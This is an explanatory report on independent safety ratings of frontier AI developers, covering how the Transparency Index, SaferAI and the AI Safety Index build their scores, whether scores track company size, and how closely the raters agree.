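# Third-party safety ratings of AI developers and whether they track company scale

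## What are outside safety ratings of AI developers, and who produces them?

Outside safety ratings of AI developers are independent scores or grades for how well the companies building the most capable AI models manage the risks of those models. The first appeared in the autumn of 2023. Non-profits, university researchers and one private individual have produced them since, mostly from documents the companies publish.

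### Ratings, benchmarks and audits

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. It defines developers as companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do, which excludes the many firms that only build products on someone else's model. Raters tend to use looser definitions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Transparency Index) covers IBM and the image company Midjourney alongside OpenAI and Google, because its team looks at prominent makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

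A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. A framework typically names the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as help with building biological weapons, and the precautions it will take if a model has them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies each promised to write one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve did and six did not, including the French company Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, did not make the promise. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and companies that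 sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

Raters turn such documents into a score by breaking the subject into indicators, the individual items on which they judge a company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 100 indicators a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. One indicator is whether the developer discloses a whistleblower protection policy. A company earns the point by publishing one, whether or not an employee could safely rely on it. A safety rating is the score or grade that a rater reaches by adding up or weighing many such judgments.

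A benchmark, by contrast, tests a model. Researchers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count how many it gets right, which provides little information about the people who run the company. Wan and colleagues think the field has concentrated on benchmarks and neglected measuring companies, although companies make the decisions that shape the technology. Some raters also include benchmark results in their grades of companies.

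An audit goes further than a rating because the auditor has access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a third party using deep access to such information, including training processes, governance records and staff interviews, to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They judged that nobody was doing this in full at the end of 2025. The closest work they found included a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, carried out by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Among groups that grade safety frameworks, they found only limited disclosed efforts to add non-public information to the public record. Some raters question companies directly, and some companies have disclosed new facts in reply, but these answers are self-reported.

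### The raters since 2023

On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then scored the policies against the practices and published the results through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. They gave two points where a company met a practice, one where it perhaps did and none where it failed, for a maximum of 84. No company scored above 82% of the maximum.

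| Company | Share of possible points, 2023 scorecard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

The reviewers noted that Amazon's response was short and less detailed, and that it lost points partly for things it did not mention. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for data controls, apparently because it thought the government's question was about user data and so wrote nothing about its training data in general. A fuller response might have raised either company's score without any change in its behavior. All six companies got credit for conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a hint that the government had worded that practice too vaguely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and put the spreadsheet online so that readers could try their own scores.

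The Transparency Index dates from the same month. Its makers come from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), states the aim of getting developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. The index therefore rates disclosure, and many of its indicators, such as water use and the pay of the people who write training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. It still belongs among the safety ratings because it also covers risk testing, safeguards and accountability, and has the longest record of any of them. The first edition scored ten developers, which averaged 37 points out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the team asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 of the 19 it contacted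 did so, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). For the third, in December 2025, only 7 of 23 agreed to, and the team compiled reports on six more from public information.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the Leverhulme scorecard, produced AI Lab Watch alone and launched the website on 30 April 2024. He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and judged the companies against the list. In his launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and asked for help finding it an institutional home. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch the following year. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so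 many numbers, he replied that they were still much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, when he posted a notice saying that he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

Two organisations with paid staff began rating AI developers in late 2024. SaferAI, a French non-profit, released its first ratings, of six companies, on 2 October. Chow (2024), in the *Time* article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5 and that Elon Musk's xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. SaferAI now rates only safety frameworks and covers the twelve companies that have one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched its AI Safety Index in November 2024. A panel of outside experts gives each company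 letter grades. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies.

### Funders and readers

These ratings are free to read, so any funding must come from sources other than subscribers. According to Chow, SaferAI's main funders are Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is funded by donations. The Transparency Index is a university project, and the Leverhulme Centre received its founding grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. AI Lab Watch had no funding at launch, according to its author.

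Some raters have other kinds of ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company it also scores, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in their paper. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. His co-authors state that they had settled all the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small. They are a reason to check who produced each score, though neither case shows that anyone distorted a score.

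The clearest evidence that people use these ratings comes from legislation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Journalists also write about the ratings, and the Future of Life Institute lists coverage of its index in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and many other outlets. Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a model to check what liabilities they might inherit, though this is more a prediction than a report of current use. The most important readers may be the AI companies themselves. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings might push developers to improve their internal processes, and that they were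 meant to fill a gap until governments made such assessments themselves.

### Size, capability and the company behind the company

All these uses assume that a higher score means safer practice, but it could also reflect a bigger company. Testing this requires a definition of size. Here, scale means how big a developer is by any of four measures. Market value is what investors think the whole company is worth; for a firm without listed shares, the figure usually comes from its latest fundraising round. Revenue is what it earns from customers in a year. Staff is the number of people it employs. Computing power is the stock of specialised chips it can use, or the amount of calculation it uses to train a model. Outsiders often have to estimate computing power because training compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least, according to Wan and colleagues. A developer can rank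 high on one measure and much lower on another. In 2025 OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world, yet it employed a small fraction of the people that IBM did.

Capability, or what a developer's models can do, is a separate measure. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing power or spending, which are proxies for capability. Lawmakers often prefer these proxies because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but they can become outdated. Early rules for frontier models relied on the computing power used in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. Developers later relied more on reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, and on letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

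Another reason to distinguish capability from headcount is that a developer whose models come close to dangerous abilities has more to test and report than one whose models lag behind. If scores rose with capability, that might reflect a greater need for precautions, but a rise with headcount would need another explanation.

Researchers must also decide whether to measure the size of the AI developer or its parent company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and employs many times more people. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute list Google DeepMind, while the Transparency Index lists Google. Wan and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they sorted developers into established firms and start-ups. They counted xAI and DeepSeek as start-ups, but noted that xAI by then included the social network X and that DeepSeek is owned and funded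 by High-Flyer, an established Chinese hedge fund. Neither the parent's size nor the developer's is clearly the right measure. A parent's lawyers and security engineers may well help its AI developer, whereas its advertising sales staff presumably do not. A study that uses the parent's figures for one company and the developer's own for another can create or hide a pattern through that choice alone.

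### Two identical companies

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have the same safety practices. Both spend three weeks before each release testing whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both hold the model back if it fails. Both let any engineer raise concerns directly with the board. Alder has fifty people to document all this. They write a long safety framework, publish the test results, keep the whistleblowing policy on the website up to date and answer every questionnaire within a week. Birch keeps the same rules in an internal file, and the two engineers who wrote them are busy testing the next model.

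A rater who works from public documents will score Alder higher. That gap is size bias, the part of a score that comes from a company's size rather than the quality being rated. Real companies are never so evenly matched. Alder's fifty people might also notice dangers that Birch's two engineers miss, in which case Alder would deserve some of its lead. The central question about the ratings is how much of the difference in scores between large and small developers is deserved.

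Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices might score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documentation. They stopped counting research papers and other publications partly because companies publish such different amounts, which could favor the larger ones. But ratings can also give a large company too little credit. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader remarked that Google, with its long experience of protecting assets, probably had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman agreed, and said he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture this.

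Arguments of this kind are hard to settle because none of the AI raters described here has scored more than fourteen companies at a time. Researchers who study ESG ratings, the scores for environmental, social and governance performance that agencies sell mainly to investors, have looked for size bias across thousands of firms.

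## How is a rating built, from evidence to final grade?

Raters pick the companies, decide what to judge them on, collect evidence, turn the evidence into marks and combine the marks into a single number. Each step involves choices that can introduce size bias. The AI Safety Index, the SaferAI ratings and the Transparency Index all follow this sequence, but they handle almost every step differently.

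### Which companies get a score

Capability largely determines which companies appear in the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. It looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the cut-off, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Mistral, the only European company among the nine, is new to the index. A list chosen this way contains few small developers, which makes any effect of company size harder to detect.

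SaferAI rates only published safety frameworks, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) includes scores for some fairly small firms, such as the coding start-up Magic, alongside Microsoft and Amazon. It leaves out DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which are in the AI Safety Index, because they have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave each of these four an F or a D- for safety frameworks. Cohere, which has published a framework, comes last in SaferAI's ranking with 8%.

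For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues wanted a mix of company types, kinds of model and regions. They left out universities, non-profits and companies that had not released a model in 2025. They scored the seven developers that agreed to take part, plus six that did not take part but that they considered too significant to omit. They chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and several others declined and received no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy to write a report.

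### What the raters look for

The 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index fall into six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs on its best current models, including human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Current Harms covers safety benchmark results, privacy and watermarks in AI-generated content. This edition adds items on serious incidents and military work to that domain. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing includes a company's lobbying on AI laws and whether it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. One of the ten indicators in this domain is whether the company answered the institute's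 survey.

For the remaining domain, Safety Frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected. The institute's own panel assigns the grades, but the two organizations' ratings are not fully independent in this domain.

SaferAI uses 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues derived them from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, who adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four dimensions. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet. Under risk analysis and evaluation, a company should state how much risk it will accept and translate that into measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities, the company's safeguards must then meet a certain standard. Risk treatment covers the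 safeguards, such as security against the theft of a model. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the public is told.

One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the maximum amount of each type of risk it will accept. A company could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario in words. Every company scores below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many use terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and expect low scores from a young industry. A score of 34% therefore means that a company's framework is far from what SaferAI would expect in aviation or nuclear power. The score does not measure how likely an accident is.

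The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about the consequences. Twelve indicators cover how companies acquire data and only five are listed under risks, although others cover safeguards, incident reporting and accountability. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for the 2025 edition, in which 55 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged.

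Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In earlier editions a company could get credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team also relaxed some rules, so a company can sometimes earn a point by explaining why information is missing. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy its training used, and it can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that knows. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

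### Where the evidence comes from

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They read companies' technical reports, policies and research papers, as well as interviews with executives and testimony to governments. They used journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April they emailed each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and testing by outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets, with one entry for each company on each indicator. They added background on Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of voluntary disclosure.

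The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it considers a significant limitation given the stakes. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company with little evidence of good practices has poor ones or is just secretive. Some important matters leave almost no public evidence. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. The institute also accepts that it may undervalue safety culture, which is difficult to document.

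SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues justify this partly by the differences in how much companies publish. They also argue that a framework commits a company to continuing a practice, while a research paper may describe something it did once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of faults to look for. If the company's current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it.

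This approach takes commitments at face value, so a framework can earn marks for a promise that the company then breaks. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The opposite worry is that a company may do more than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still reveals a weak framework. By this standard, Birch, the hypothetical developer with its rules in an internal file, would deserve to score below Alder. This is a defensible way to rate public accountability but a less convincing way to rate safety.

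Developers also revise their frameworks after they have been rated. In its December 2025 paper, SaferAI scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw evidence on the newer policy and criticized it for weakening a commitment to pause development unilaterally. The figures on SaferAI's ratings website, which the institute says was last updated in July 2026, may differ from those in the paper.

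For the Transparency Index, seven companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports, addressing each of the 100 indicators for one flagship model. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, partly because their staff needed clearance to release some of the information. Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the other six companies from websites, code repositories, research papers and documents the companies had filed with regulators.

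They also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search for information on the same six companies, and compared its results with their own. For the average company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on eight indicators, and found information they had overlooked on 13. It also returned a good deal of irrelevant material that only an expert could weed out. The team added everything useful to the reports. Since careful specialists overlooked material on 13 of 100 indicators, a rating that relies on people searching public documents will probably miss some good practices, especially where companies scatter their disclosures across many pages.

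Wan and colleagues acknowledge that searching in English may have put non-American companies at a disadvantage, even though a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also suspect that some indicators reflect American or Western ideas of accountability. For example, a Chinese developer may answer to its government through channels that the index does not cover.

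### Turning evidence into marks

The Transparency Index leaves its scorers the least room for judgment. Each indicator is worth one point or none. Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of judgments. They settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yes answers as the final scores, would agree about 52% of the time, so the actual rate indicates that the definitions are fairly clear.

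Each company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Many exchanged long emails with the team or arranged meetings. Companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points between draft and final. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains are large compared with many of the gaps in the final table, such as the six points between Google and OpenAI. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether they reflect openness or simply having staff available to reply.

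SaferAI's scorers choose among seven levels for each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. They give 10% if the framework barely acknowledges the subject, 25% if it deals with part of it in sparse detail, and 50% if it sets out a structured approach with important gaps. The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a brief mention from no mention. Firm wording counts for more than hedged wording, so a company that "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that says it will pause. For some criteria there are two ways to earn full marks, such as evaluating models thoroughly in-house or having outsiders do it.

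One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored risk governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. Together they gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation. SaferAI publishes these explanations with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check the reasoning. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could sometimes disagree about whether a passage counts as "partially addressed" or "moderately addressed".

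A more basic limit is that the criteria measure whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company would score well for defining a clear threshold for dangerous abilities, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass. It would also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it hired an auditor without the necessary expertise. To catch such cases, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

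In the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers read the grading sheets and give each company a letter grade in each domain, though each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, several other machine learning researchers and specialists in AI governance. Reviewers receive a description of what each grade requires and are supposed to apply it in absolute terms, whatever a company's size or location. A small company should therefore not get a lower grade just because a rival did better, but size bias is still possible because a company with more staff can supply more evidence that it meets the standard.

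Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, got reasonable marks for quality, but reviewers lowered the company's governance grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. A fixed formula could easily have missed this. Discretion also lets reviewers treat similar facts differently. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favor that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work, but reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic.

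The Future of Life Institute recognizes that letting experts use their own judgment makes it harder to keep grades consistent. Outsiders cannot tell how inconsistent the grading is, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A C could come from reviewers who all gave the company a C, or from a panel split between B and D.

### Weights, averages and final scores

The Transparency Index has the simplest arithmetic, as the final score is the number of points out of 100. Weighting all indicators equally is still a choice, because it makes disclosing how much water a training run used count as much as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would refuse to release a model. Each of the three broad domains counts in proportion to its number of indicators, so resources such as data and computing power make up 34% of the total. The latest scores come from the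 third edition, published on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Who wrote the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
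| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage of their paper, but these figures don't match the ones in their table. Only the table's figures fit the average of 40.69 that they report for all 13 companies.

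SaferAI weights its criteria by how important its researchers think they are. It applies weights at each level as it combines criteria into groups, groups into dimensions, and dimensions into a total. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a grading sheet from July, includes an earlier set of SaferAI's scores and weights. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks that researchers have already described and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. These two criteria had equal weight, so it scored 30% for known risks. Known risks made up 40% of the risk identification dimension and contributed 12 points. The search for unknown risks made up 20%, and Anthropic scored zero on it. Anthropic's score for the whole dimension was 28%, so the remaining 16 points must have come from the third group, risk modeling, in which a company works out step by step how a danger could lead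 to harm.

The last step is a plain average, because each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter. In the current ratings, Anthropic has 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25

Stelling and colleagues report this as 34%, the highest score of the twelve.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
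|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
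| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A single judgment can also matter under these weights. On the July 2025 sheet, the criterion on covering known risks made up 5% of the total score (half of a group that made up 40% of a dimension worth a quarter of the total). Moving a company from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" on this criterion would raise its total by 1.25 percentage points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and Meta leads Google DeepMind by about the same. If SaferAI still uses those weights, one debatable call could reverse either order. It would take a whole series of such calls to close the 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta.

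Stelling and colleagues calculated the peer ceiling in the bottom row by taking the highest mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combining these marks using the normal weights. Suppose there were only two criteria with equal weight, and one company scored 50% and 10% while another scored 10% and 50%. Each would average 30%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 50%. In the real ratings, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. It is highest for risk governance, at 75% against a median of 20%, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries.

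The 54% ceiling helps answer companies that call the criteria unrealistic, since some competitor has already put each of these commitments in writing. It does not show that one company could adopt all of them at a bearable cost, or that doing so would reduce risk in proportion. Stelling and colleagues give a ceiling of 51% in their abstract. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is 28% in their summary and 39% in their full results. OpenAI itself scored 28% in that dimension, so a 28% ceiling could be right only if no other company beat OpenAI on any of the criteria. That is unlikely given that Meta scored 27%, so 54% is probably correct.

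For the AI Safety Index, the institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the final score, however many indicators it has, which keeps easily documented topics from dominating. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would count for about 4% of the final score and each of the ten in Information Sharing for less than 2%.

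| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
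| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A reader who tries to reproduce these scores from the letters will get slightly different results. The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's letters, in the order of the table, convert to:

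(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

Anthropic's published overall score is 2.66. The institute most likely averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to letter grades only for display. A domain score of 2.6 would then appear as a C+, because a B- requires 2.7, and a reader converting the letter back to a number would get 2.3. Anthropic's six letter grades would therefore be consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

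The other numbers are also consistent with the Future of Life Institute rounding scores down to a letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, yet its overall grade is a C+. In the previous edition, Alibaba Cloud got a D- for a score of 0.98, just short of the 1.0 needed for a D. For all nine companies in the current table, the average of the letter grades is lower than the published score, which would be unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest letter. The 2026 report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Under this rule the table is right, because a C+ starts at 2.3.

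Rounding down hides the most detail at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai has three Fs, and its letter grades average 0.57, compared with a published score of 0.88. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades average 0.68, which would rank it above Z.ai, but its published score is lower than Z.ai's. The two published scores differ by only 0.01, so one reviewer changing one grade by a single step could reverse their order.

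## How far do the raters agree, and how is disagreement measured?

Five developers appear in all three of the main AI ratings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Every rater puts Anthropic first and xAI last of the five, but no two raters rank the other three in the same order. With so few shared companies, it is hard to tell real agreement from chance.

### Correlation and rank correlation

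A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The most common version, Pearson's correlation, is 1 if the scores form a perfect rising line when plotted against each other and -1 if they form a perfect falling line. It is near 0 if one score is little help in predicting the other. Two raters can have a high correlation and still give very different scores. If one rater always gave 20 points less than the other, the correlation would be 1, even though they would disagree about every company's score.

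The AI raters use letter grades, weighted percentages and counts of disclosures, so there is no way to say whether a C+ from the Future of Life Institute is better than 34% from SaferAI. Their orderings are easier to compare. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with a rank and uses the difference d between a company's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

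Here n is the number of companies. Identical orderings give 1 and opposite orderings give -1. Because the formula squares the differences, one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones.

Eight companies appear in both the latest AI Safety Index and the latest Transparency Index, if Google DeepMind and Google count as the same developer. Ranking them from 1 to 8 on each gives:

| Company | AI Safety Index rank | Transparency Index rank | d | d² |
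|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | -2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the rank correlation is:

1 - (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 0.79

DeepSeek accounts for half of that 18. It got an F in four of the AI Safety Index's six domains, yet it scored one point more than Meta on the Transparency Index. A developer can earn transparency points by releasing its model's weights, as DeepSeek does, or by describing how it trained the model, even if it has no safety policy. The correlation would be 0.93 without DeepSeek and 0.68 without Anthropic.

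### What a handful of companies can show

The same calculation gives a higher figure for one of the other two pairs and a lower figure for the other. The last column shows how often a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur if one of the two orderings were random.

| Ratings compared | Shared companies | Rank correlation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 8.3% |
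| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 | 2.8% |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 | 30% |

The highest correlation is not the strongest evidence of agreement, because a high correlation among only a few companies can arise by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. One ranking matches a given order exactly and one reverses it, so a random ranking has a 2 in 120 (1.7%) chance of a perfect correlation in either direction. Four more rankings differ from the given order only by a swap of two neighbors, which gives a correlation of 0.90, and their reversals give −0.90. A random ranking therefore has a 10 in 120 (8.3%) chance of a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

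Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With five companies, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal meets this standard. A researcher who had decided in advance to look only for positive agreement could halve the probabilities, and a correlation of 0.90 would then just pass at 4.2%. Because its significance depends on this choice, a correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence either way.

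The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind less than a point apart. If the two swapped places in its ranking, SaferAI's correlation with the AI Safety Index would rise from 0.90 to 1, and its correlation with the Transparency Index would rise from 0.54 to 0.71.

Timing also matters because the SaferAI scores are seven months older than the AI Safety Index grades. The Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth in the index's previous edition, from winter 2025. SaferAI's scores have a correlation of only 0.70 with that edition's grades, although the two are closer in time.

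The choice of companies could matter more than any of this. The top three on the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are missing from the other two ratings, so they drop out of every comparison. If the AI Safety Index panel had also graded these three and put them at the bottom, in the same order as on the Transparency Index, the correlation between the two indexes would have fallen from 0.79 to -0.28. If the panel had put them at the top, the correlation would have risen to 0.92. Nobody knows what grades they would have received, so the 0.79 applies only to the kind of company that both raters chose to cover.

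### Measures for more than two raters

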